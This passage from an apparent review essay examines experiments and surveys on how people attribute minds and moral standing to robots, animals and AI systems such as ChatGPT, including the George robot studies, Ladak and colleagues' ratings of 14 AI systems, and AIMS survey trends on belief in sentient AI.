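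Ward and his colleagues call this the *harm-made mind*. They explain it by the dyadic template, in which a wrong requires someone who suffers. But participants also credited the victims with more self-control and planning, which a victim doesn't need in order to suffer. Under typecasting, people should even see less of both in a victim.

In the last study, the victim was Sharon, an ordinary adult whose boss physically abused her. Participants who read about the abuse thought she had less mind and was less able to feel pain than those who did not. Her ratings may have had little room to rise, but that would not explain why they fell. The researchers suggest that people dehumanize victims who clearly have minds but attribute minds to victims who seem to lack them.

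Participants may also have treated the harm as evidence about the victim's mind. In the story about George, a robot, the scientist repeatedly stabs its sensors because he envies its creator, and a reader might reasonably suppose that he wouldn't bother if George never reacted. That inference would rest on the scientist's behaviour and wouldn't require a moral judgment. The result for the corpse is harder to explain this way.

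### Two larger experiments with George

*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024) reports two preregistered replications, with 429 and 677 participants. Half of the participants read that Dr Richardson stabs the sensors of a robot called George, and half read that he re-oils its circuits. In the original story, George could detect and show emotions such as happiness and fear. Half of each group read this description, and the others read that George had no emotional abilities. Participants rated their agreement that George can feel pain from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

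| Experiment | George's emotional abilities | Stabbed | Oiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Detects and shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First | None | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second | Detects and shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second | None | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Stabbing raised the pain ratings significantly in both experiments, by about 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations (calculated from the published tests). Both effects are smaller than the smallest one Ward and his colleagues reported, which was 0.38. Every average rating was also well below the midpoint of 4, so stabbing George mostly made people deny less firmly that it feels pain.

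In the second experiment, the researchers changed the story to say that Dr Richardson knew his actions were harmful to the robot, George. This made his intention clearer, but it also implied that George could be harmed. This hint may partly explain the slightly larger effect in that experiment.

The clear increase in overall score that Ward and his colleagues had found did not replicate. When participants rated George on the capacities from the 2007 survey, stabbing lowered the overall score by only 0.05 points in the first experiment and 0.01 in the second, and neither change was significant.

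### Whether harm also dehumanizes the robot

The claim that stabbing also dehumanized George comes from a mediation analysis. Among participants who gave George the same pain rating, those who had read about the stabbing saw slightly less mind in it overall, by 0.18 and 0.21 of a point. The researchers suggest that these participants may have been justifying the harm to themselves, or reducing their unease about a robot with emotions.

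The same pattern could arise without dehumanization. Suppose reading about the stabbing adds one point to everyone's pain rating and changes nothing else. A sceptic who would have rated George's pain 1 now rates it 2. The analysis compares her with people in the oiling group who gave a 2 without this push, and who probably take robots' minds more seriously in general. She will therefore see less mind in George than they do, although reading about the stabbing has not reduced the mind she sees in it.

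If this is what happened, the increase through perceived pain and the apparent decrease should roughly cancel out and leave the overall score unchanged, as they did. Some participants may still have dehumanized George, but the results give no particular reason to think so.

### A burn, a taser and a flower

Küster and Swiderska used pictures to separate visible harm from the intention to cause it. Each of 253 participants saw one computer-generated face, either human or robotic. A hand pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower, and in half the pictures the face already had a burn.

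The burn raised the perceived capacity for experience, explaining about 3% of the variation that the other factors did not explain (partial η² = 0.03). Swapping the flower for the taser made no significant difference (*p* = 0.11). This is a problem for the idea that people supply a mind to complete an immoral act, since participants judged the taser morally worse than the flower but did not see significantly more mind in its target. A burn may instead raise perceived experience by making a face look able to feel pain.

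In the published averages, the burn raised the human face's score by about 0.8 on a seven-point scale and the robotic face's by about 0.2. The difference between these effects was not significant, but unlike Sharon, the human face clearly didn't lose perceived mind.

### Repairing a robot

If people perceive feeling in order to complete a moral act, kindness should have the same effect as cruelty. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, asked 129 people in Japan, mostly young acquaintances of the research team, to imagine that a relative's housework robot had broken down. In one version, the participant repaired the robot, and in another, the participant only moved it to the next room. In the other two versions, the relative did these things while the participant watched.

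Participants who imagined repairing the robot thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it (*p* = 0.004). When the relative did the work, repairing the robot rather than moving it made no significant difference (*p* = 0.87). The difference between these two effects was significant but modest (*p* = 0.035, partial η² = 0.035). Across all the experience items, the effect was weaker and not significant (*p* = 0.09).

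The repaired robot might seem more capable of pleasure simply because it works and the other one doesn't. The versions with the relative count against this explanation, because the robot worked again in one of those too. So it seems to matter that people imagine doing the repair themselves. Tanibe and colleagues suggest that this makes people more aware of themselves as the one who acts, and so of the robot as the one who benefits. Another possibility is that people grow attached to things they have worked on.

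People who imagined making the repair were also more willing to give the robot moral rights (*p* = 0.04) and more reluctant to throw it away (*p* = 0.03), but no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Tanibe and colleagues estimate that perceived pleasure accounts for both increases. However, they measured perceived pleasure without varying it, so participants may have become protective of the robot first and credited it with pleasure afterwards.

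The finding also affects the comparison in George's story between stabbing and oiling, which is a kind of help. If oiling also made George seem to have more mind, the comparison would understate the effect of stabbing. The researchers think this is unlikely because their participants were only bystanders, and helping had no effect on Tanibe's bystanders.

### Denying minds to animals used for food

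Meat eaters have a motive to see less mind in animals. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues report three studies of this motive. In the first, people attributed lower mental capacities to animals they considered suitable to eat, but this correlation might arise because people choose to eat animals that seem to have less mind. In the second, reminding meat eaters of the link between meat and animal suffering made them more inclined to deny that food animals have minds.

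The third study gives the clearest evidence about causal order. Bastian and colleagues found that expecting to eat meat shortly led people to attribute less mind to animals. Those who denied more mind also felt less bad about eating meat, although this last step again depends on a mediator that the researchers measured rather than manipulated.

*Revisiting The Motivated Denial Of Mind To Animals Used For Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) supports the idea of motivated denial, though some of the evidence is weaker than in the original. It covers only the first two of Bastian and colleagues' studies, so it doesn't show whether expecting to eat meat has the effect they found.

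Motivated denial counts against a simple one-way account, but it also supports that account's claim that perceived mind affects moral concern. Denying an animal's mind can make meat eaters more comfortable only if they would care more about an animal with more mind. Pork eaters also seem able to disregard a pig's intelligence without denying it.

### A talking robot made of apple jelly

*Edible agents with perceptible minds* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much of a mind an edible robot seemed to have and measured how people felt about eating it. The researchers made the small robot from gelatin, sugar and apple juice, with thin arms and eyes drawn in edible ink. Air pumped into two chambers made it sway. In an earlier experiment with a simpler version, movement had made people feel guilty about eating the robot.

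In this experiment, 1,094 Japanese adults watched two videos online and did not eat anything. In one video, the robot gives calm advice about a person's worries in a low male voice. In the other, it makes baby noises and acts pleased at a wave of the hand, frightened when a toy inflates, and angry when the toy inflates again.

The videos changed perceived mind as the researchers intended. Participants rated the adviser much higher on agency (effect size 0.80) and the baby much higher on experience (0.72). An effect size of 1 would mean that everyone who saw a difference saw it in the same direction. Yet participants expected to feel about as guilty eating one robot as the other (*p* = 0.10), and were slightly more reluctant to eat the adviser (effect size 0.27). The published statistics imply that only about 320 participants gave the two robots different scores for reluctance, and only about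 290 did for guilt.

If only experience counts, the baby should have caused more guilt. But it also had less agency, so the result fits the two-source hypothesis, under which the differences in experience and agency could cancel out. To distinguish the two hypotheses, the researchers would have needed a robot high in both experience and agency, or low in both. Reluctance to eat is also a poor measure of moral standing, since people might be disgusted by jelly that talks or wary of an unfamiliar food.

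Guilt correlated at 0.14 with perceived agency and 0.19 with perceived experience. With more than a thousand participants, correlations of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, but even the larger one accounts for less than 4% of the variation in guilt. The researchers report no significant relationship between perceived mind and either reluctance or guilt, but they tested only whether the correlations for agency and experience differed from each other.

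### How much the reverse effect could explain

A two-way link weakens the evidence from surveys more than that from experiments. The reverse effect could explain some of the correlation between perceived experience and reluctance to harm in the 2007 survey, but probably not most of it. Stabbing George raised its pain ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 of a point, whereas Küster and Swiderska's participants rated the human face about 2.8 points higher for pain than the robotic one. However, a lifetime of moral teaching may have a larger effect than one short story. The reverse effect is likely to matter most for beings whose feelings are in doubt, such as robots, fish or patients in a vegetative state.

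The best support for the claim therefore comes from experiments that varied a being's capacity to feel separately from its capacity to think. Lee and colleagues found that the capacity to feel had an effect for robots, and Sytsma and Machery found that it had one for monkeys but not for an alien race.

The two experiments with George also test this. In a pretest with 75 people, describing George's emotional abilities raised its perceived capacity for feelings from 1.48 to 3.25 out of 7, without significantly changing its perceived capacity to think and act. In the main experiments, this description had no significant overall effect on how right or wrong people thought Dr Richardson's actions were. But the overall effect combines stabbing with oiling. If people care about George's feelings, the description should make stabbing seem worse and oiling seem better, and these changes would cancel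 out.

A more relevant measure is the gap between the ratings for stabbing and for oiling. It was wider for the emotional George in both experiments, by roughly 0.4 and 0.3 of a point, though neither difference was quite significant (*p* = 0.079 and 0.082). Combining the two results gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, which is modest evidence that perceived feeling affected moral judgment, although the researchers treat each result as a failure to find an effect.

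Most of the disapproval had another source. On a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), stabbing averaged 2.33 in the first experiment and 2.72 in the second, although most participants doubted that George feels pain. Damage to someone else's property can't explain the disapproval in the second experiment, because in that story Dr Richardson had built George himself and stabbed it out of boredom. Participants who read about the stabbing also thought Dr Richardson much less kind and helpful towards people in general, so many of them may have been condemning his character, regardless of their views about George.

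## Ratings, experiments and surveys on chatbots and other AI in use

The robot George and the trablans exist only in experiments, so participants knew nothing about them except what they had read. People who answer questions about ChatGPT, Siri or a self-driving Tesla already have opinions from using these products or hearing about them. Their answers show how much moral standing people give to current AI systems, but are less useful for finding out why, because the systems differ in many ways at once.

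### Fourteen AI systems on the same scales

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 participants about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, ranging from a plate to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26, chosen at random, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. The study measured agency, experience, moral standing and moral agency with two questions each. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

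| Measure | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral standing | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |

Jennie is a robotic puppy that responds to touch with lifelike movements, facial expressions and sounds. Cicero, built by Meta, plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. Of the 14 systems, Jennie scored lowest on agency but highest on experience and moral standing. Cicero scored highest on agency, but participants gave it less moral standing than the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika and Wysa. Participants gave even Jennie much less moral standing than an ant, and they rated the Roomba vacuum cleaner only 7 points above a rock.

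The contrast between Jennie and Cicero may not show that only the perceived capacity to feel affects moral standing, because participants read that Cicero uses "deceptive strategies", and people give less standing to animals they consider harmful. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a fairer test because its description said only that it plays chess, Go and shogi better than the best humans. Like Cicero, it scored near the top of the AI systems on agency and below the chatbots on moral standing. Superhuman skill can evidently make a program seem better at planning without giving it much moral standing.

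Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla had the most moral standing of the 14 AIs. Ladak and colleagues point out that all four have bodies, which may have raised their standing, as a human-like body did in the conjoint experiment with 11 features. Roomba also has a body but came last, so a body alone isn't enough for high standing. Some participants may have been thinking of what a Tesla costs its owner, but a further analysis suggested that concern for owners is unlikely to explain the findings.

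### What an extra point of agency is worth

In the 2007 survey, largely different people rated the characters' minds and answered the moral questions, but Ladak and colleagues had the same people do both. The researchers then fitted a *mixed-effects regression*, which estimates how much moral standing rises with each point of agency when experience stays the same, and the reverse. The method allows for participants who give everything high ratings, and for systems that have more standing for reasons the other ratings don't capture. For the 14 AI systems, the result was:

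moral standing = 17.2 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

If two people give ChatGPT the same rating for experience but one rates its agency 20 points higher, the equation predicts that she will rate its moral standing 4 points higher. If they agree about its agency but differ by 20 points on experience, the predicted difference is 8.6 points. Experience therefore had more than twice the weight of agency, but agency still contributed, as the two-source hypothesis implies. The estimate of 0.20 for agency has a standard error of only 0.01, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its effect.

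The equation also casts doubt on the obvious reading of Jennie and Cicero. Cicero's lead of nearly 18 points in agency adds about 3.5 points to its predicted standing. Jennie's lead in experience is at most 12 points, because no AI scored below 4.9, so it adds at most about 5.2 points (12 × 0.43). The difference in perceived mind should therefore put Jennie ahead by less than 2 points.

Judging by the effect sizes, the actual gap between Jennie and Cicero was at least 11 points. The researchers class both this gap and the 17.5-point gap between Jennie and Roomba as medium, which they define as 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. If 17.5 points is at most 0.8 standard deviations, then one standard deviation is at least 22 points, and half of that is 11. Most of Jennie's advantage over Cicero must therefore come from something other than perceived agency and experience, such as its puppy-like looks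 or its role as a companion.

The regression relies mainly on differences in how participants rated the same system, which are better evidence but still correlational. Participants answered all eight questions about a system on one page, so someone fond of Alexa may have rated it higher on everything. People may also see more feeling in a system because they already think it would be wrong to harm it. Agency and experience together accounted for only 18% of the variation in the moral standing they gave AI systems.

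### AI systems compared with other entities

When Ladak and colleagues analysed all 26 entities together, agency counted for almost twice as much among the AI systems as among the others. (The figures for AI differ slightly from those in the equation because this is a different model.)

| Effect on moral standing | AI systems | Other entities |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra point of agency | 0.25 | 0.13 |
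| Each extra point of experience | 0.52 | 0.43 |

They suggest that the usual links between agency and responsibility, and between experience and moral standing, become less clear when a being can have agency without experience. The choice of the other 12 entities may also have contributed, because some of them weaken the relation between agency and moral standing outside AI. A toddler scored about the same as Cicero on agency, but people give toddlers very high moral standing. Participants also thought it quite wrong to harm a river, which has almost no perceived agency.

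The model also implies that people give an entity less standing just because it is an AI. For an entity that scores 30 on agency and 10 on experience, it predicts a moral standing of about 27 if the entity is an AI and 41 if it isn't. An AI would need roughly 25 more points of perceived experience to reach the same standing. Participants in the experiments by Caviola and his co-authors similarly favored humans over equally capable chimpanzees. However, hardly any of the non-AI entities scored near 30 and 10, so the figure of 41 is not very reliable.

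The ratings give little support to typecasting, which implies that someone who sees a system as a potential victim should hold it less responsible. Participants rated the Tesla about as high on moral agency as a chimpanzee, but it also came fourth among the AI systems on moral standing, and Sophia was near the top on both. Each extra point of perceived experience went with 0.26 points more moral agency. Some participants may take AI more seriously than others do, which would raise their ratings of both.

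### Thinking without planning

Participants rated ChatGPT below an ant on agency and level with a rock on experience. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result for agency. Its 529 participants rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots on a factor called Thinking. They rated it below everything except robots on experience.

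The two findings are compatible if people think that ChatGPT reasons better than an ant but that only the ant has aims of its own. Ladak and colleagues asked about making plans, working towards goals and exercising self-control. A chatbot that only answers questions, however well, doesn't obviously do any of these. The figure of 0.20 therefore applies to seeming to plan and exercise self-control, and may not apply to seeming intelligent. To measure the effect of seeming intelligent, researchers would need to ask the same people how intelligent a chatbot is and how wrong it would be to harm it.

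### Demonstrations of what a chatbot can do

Showing people what a chatbot can do is a simple way to make it seem more intelligent. In a 2023 experiment by Jacobs and others, which Ladak and colleagues summarise, people read three short prompts and ChatGPT's answers. Their ratings of its agency and experience both rose, and they rated its agency higher than its experience.

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments on how exposure to chatbots affects people's perception of their minds. Some participants read examples of a chatbot's answers and others talked to it themselves. Exposure raised perceived agency and, in some cases, perceived experience. The systems were ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, according to *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026), an article by one of the researchers that doesn't give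 their versions.

If a clever answer makes a chatbot seem more able to feel, people may be inferring feeling from intelligence, as in one of the predictions about Pell, the care-home robot. This effect seems less dependable than the rise in perceived agency, since it occurred only in some cases. The researchers' examples of clever answers could also show humour and creativity as well as intelligence, and those qualities may suggest feeling directly.

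Reading selected answers sometimes increased perceived mind more than a live conversation did. According to the article, this was because many participants used the chatbot like a search engine, asking plain factual questions, and so saw less of what it could do. If that is right, the content of the answers matters more than personal contact with the chatbot. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to look things up might see less mind in it than someone who has read a few of its jokes.

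Some of the increase may have nothing to do with chatbots. In the 2025 thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs reports that people also rated their own agency and experience higher after seeing a language model's answers. The answers may have made them think about their own minds, but they may also have given higher ratings because they were answering similar questions again. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need to compare them with people who give both sets of ratings without seeing any answers in between.

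The thesis also reports that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to language models, but not how much agency, and that this relation depended on their previous exposure. Lonely people may want a companion that can feel more than one that can plan well. The finding is another reason to doubt that people attribute feelings to a chatbot based only on how intelligent it seems.

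These experiments measured perceived mind, not moral standing. The regression figures for AI systems give a rough idea of how moral standing might change. If a demonstration raised a chatbot's perceived agency by 10 points and its perceived experience by 5, its moral standing would rise by 10 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.43, or about 4 points out of 100. This assumes that the regression describes cause and effect, which it may not.

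### Emotional language and competence

A chatbot can talk about feelings even if it reasons poorly. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites research by Kang and others in which people perceived more consciousness in a system when it expressed its own emotions, and also when it reflected on its own thinking, which is closer to a sign of intelligence.

Perceived consciousness can rise without an equal rise in moral standing. In the experiments with imaginary aliens, signs of self-awareness made a species seem much more conscious but had a comparatively small effect on whom people rescued. People might respond the same way to a chatbot that comments thoughtfully on its own reasoning.

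*2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) describes four vignette experiments at the Sentience Institute, with 2,702 participants in total, that tried to separate the effects of autonomy and sentience. The vignettes presented an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did, while autonomy did more to make the AI seem threatening.

Sentience also raised perceived mind in general, including cognition, more than autonomy did. People may therefore infer thinking from feeling as well as feeling from thinking, which makes it harder to tell which of the two leads them to think harming a being is wrong. Autonomy is also only loosely related to intelligence, since a mediocre program can run without supervision and a superb chess program can wait for instructions.

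Chen and others showed people less than five minutes of video about language models. According to the later version of their study, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), presenting the models as companions changed the capacities that people saw in them. The instructions may partly explain the effect. The researchers told viewers to answer from experience and from what they had learned in the video, so some may just have repeated what it implied. Stone found that news stories describing language models in human terms had no more effect on perceived mind than stories describing them as computation. Perhaps hearing that people confide in a chatbot changes opinions more than hearing that it "thinks".

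*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributed experience from attributed intelligence, which is the distinction that matters here. But it studies trust, and people can trust a calculator completely without thinking that anyone could wrong it.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes an experiment in which people judge the same model through four different interfaces. If their opinion of its consciousness changes sharply between interfaces, the change must come from how people attribute consciousness. Researchers could adapt this design to moral standing with four versions of a chatbot, varying whether it gives expert or mediocre answers and whether it mentions feelings of its own. Each participant would use one version and then decide whether to delete it for a small payment.

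If people refused the payment more often when the chatbot gave expert answers, even though it never mentioned feelings, its intelligence would have made them somewhat more protective of it. The researchers would still need to check whether these participants had inferred from the answers that the chatbot could feel. The researchers would also have to promise everyone an equally good replacement, because people have a selfish reason to keep an assistant that gives expert advice.

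### How many people think that AI is conscious

Survey results on AI consciousness vary widely, largely because the questions differ. The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), a measure of moral and social perceptions of AI, asks American adults about *sentient* AI. Ladak and his co-authors report that it defined sentience for participants as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences". Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people about ChatGPT and consciousness. The table compares their result with several from AIMS.

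| Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Whether sentient AI already exists | 18% yes |
| 2023 | Whether at least some existing AI systems are sentient | 20% yes |
| 2023 | Whether ChatGPT is sentient | 10% yes |
| Published in 2024 | How conscious ChatGPT is | 67% at least to some degree |
| Late 2024, national sample | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
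| Late 2024, Prolific sample | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |

The 2021 figure comes from the Sentience Institute, and Ladak and colleagues report both 2023 figures. The two results for late 2024 come from *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026).

TrendWatching's *Study finds majority of people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT* puts the figure at 67%, which includes people who think ChatGPT is only slightly conscious or that there is only a small chance it is conscious. Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, therefore overstates the finding, because someone who sees a 5% chance that ChatGPT has experiences doesn't think that it has them.

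The AIMS results are much closer to 67% if we count respondents who answered "not sure" as well as "yes". In the national sample from late 2024, 55% gave one of those answers. Both surveys suggest that many people won't rule out conscious AI, but that far fewer are confident it exists. The questions also differ in that one is about ChatGPT and the other about any robot or AI.

"At least some degree" is also an easy standard to meet. In *Do You Mind?* (Scott, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), participants watched short videos of the language model GPT-3, Amazon's assistant Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner, and saw some degree of consciousness in all three, according to Ladak and colleagues. If people see some consciousness even in a vacuum cleaner, a small amount of perceived consciousness probably doesn't give a machine much moral standing.

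People also differ in what they mean by "consciousness". Live Science reports that, according to the researchers, laypeople do not understand phenomenal consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would. A University of Waterloo statement about the research links consciousness to planning, intentional action and self-control as well as to emotions. In the 2007 survey, too, consciousness belonged almost equally to agency and experience. So some of the 67% may have meant mainly that ChatGPT seems to think.

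People who call a chatbot conscious may not all believe it, even if they mean the same thing by the word. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) argues that identical statements about a chatbot's consciousness can express different states of mind, with different degrees of commitment. One person who says "my chatbot is conscious" may firmly believe it, while another may only be describing how the conversation feels and may not object to deleting the chatbot. A survey could tell the two apart by asking both what people believe and what they would do.

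AIMS respondents also guessed how long it will take for AI to become sentient, a question that makes it easy to overlook the possibility that it never will. Pauketat and colleagues report that the American public expects sentient AI within two to five years. But only 35% of the national sample said that sentient robots or AIs are possible at all, and 40% were not sure.

### Support for protecting AI

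People can doubt that current AI is sentient and still want to protect it, or believe that it is sentient and not care. When researchers have asked directly about moral concern, AI has usually ranked near the bottom. Ladak and colleagues describe a study in which people placed "artificial intelligence" and "robots" further from the centre of their moral circle than apple trees and murderers. In another, people placed a supercomputer, a self-driving car and an "intelligent robot" at the edge of the circle, so calling a robot intelligent was evidently not enough to bring it much closer to the centre.

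Anthis and others asked about 11 kinds of AI and found that people had the most concern for digital copies of human brains and for human-like robots, followed by digital animal brains and animal-like robots. They had the least for AI characters in video games. A copy of a human brain presumably both thinks and feels, so its place at the top fits both the two-source hypothesis and the view that only experience counts. The ranking of human-like robots is more informative, because people gave them more concern than a copied animal brain, although the animal brain would seem more likely to feel pain.

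In late 2024, 66% of the national AIMS sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, much more than these results might suggest. This figure includes people who only "somewhat" agreed and leaves out those with no opinion. It doesn't show how many respondents want to protect AI, because people could support a ban either to prevent AI suffering or because they fear sentient machines. The sample also saw AI as quite threatening, so fear probably accounts for some of the support.

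The figures depend on where researchers find their participants. Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 survey to 1,099 people in a nationally representative sample and 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Support for the ban was 57% on Prolific, 9 percentage points lower than in the national sample. Prolific participants also attributed less mind to AI and showed less moral concern for it.

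All participants in the comparison of 26 entities came from Prolific, so the moral standing of Jennie, ChatGPT and the rest may be somewhat higher among Americans in general. Adjusting for age, income and similar characteristics wouldn't correct the problem, because unmeasured differences accounted for about 96% of the gap in moral concern. The relation between perceived feeling and moral standing may be more stable than the average scores, but this needs checking in a national sample.

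### Whether attributions have risen

AI improved greatly between 2021 and 2024, but the share of Americans who think sentient AI exists hardly changed, going from 18% in 2021 to 20% in 2023 and 17% in late 2024. With samples of about 1,100 people, chance alone could produce the fall from 20% to 17% (*z* ≈ 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96). The difference between the national and Prolific samples in 2024 was twice as large as that fall.

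Pauketat reports that other AIMS measures, of perceived mind and of moral concern for AI welfare, rose significantly from 2021 to 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These increases are compatible with a flat share of people answering "yes" when asked whether any AI is sentient, because someone who raises their rating of AI's capacity for thought from 20 to 40 may still answer "no".

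Support for banning sentient AI seems to have grown from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. But the Sentience Institute has also published a figure of 69% for 2023, and if that is the right comparison, support fell slightly in 2024. Either way, opposition to creating sentient AI has not clearly risen or fallen since ChatGPT became familiar.

Newer AI systems don't automatically seem to have more of a mind, even when they can do far more. In the study of 26 entities, participants gave ChatGPT slightly more moral standing than Siri and Alexa, but saw no more capacity for pain or pleasure in it. They rated all three lower on agency than AlphaZero, a game-playing system older than ChatGPT.

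Comparisons with earlier ratings don't show a rise either. Respondents in the 2007 survey placed Kismet's agency between a chimpanzee's and a five-year-old's, whereas those in the newer study placed all the AI systems well below a chimpanzee. The comparison is crude because the questions were different and the 2007 respondents compared characters in pairs. Such choices can affect the answers. In Jacobs's thesis, people preferred human art over AI art more strongly when they had to choose between works than when they rated them on a scale.

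The results on familiarity are also mixed. Live Science reports that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it. In the study of 26 entities, people more familiar with AI gave it slightly more moral standing, even after allowing for how much agency and experience they saw in it. But in the 2024 AIMS survey, the Prolific sample was less likely than the national sample to believe that sentient AI exists, although more of its members had talked with a robot or an AI (64% compared with 29%).

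Using chatbots may still increase perceived mind somewhat, since people with more exposure to AI showed more moral concern within the AIMS data. If so, other differences between the two samples must have outweighed this effect. Alternatively, people inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may use chatbots more. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving chatbots to randomly chosen people who don't yet use them and asking about moral standing some months later.

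The Sentience Institute ran another wave of AIMS in 2025. Repeating the ratings of all 26 entities would also be useful, because a rock and a Roomba have changed little since the first study. If ChatGPT's scores rose while theirs stayed the same, the rise probably wouldn't be due to a general change in how people use the scale. The researchers would have to show some participants the old two-sentence description of ChatGPT and others an updated one, to find out whether people had changed their minds or were just responding to a longer list of abilities.
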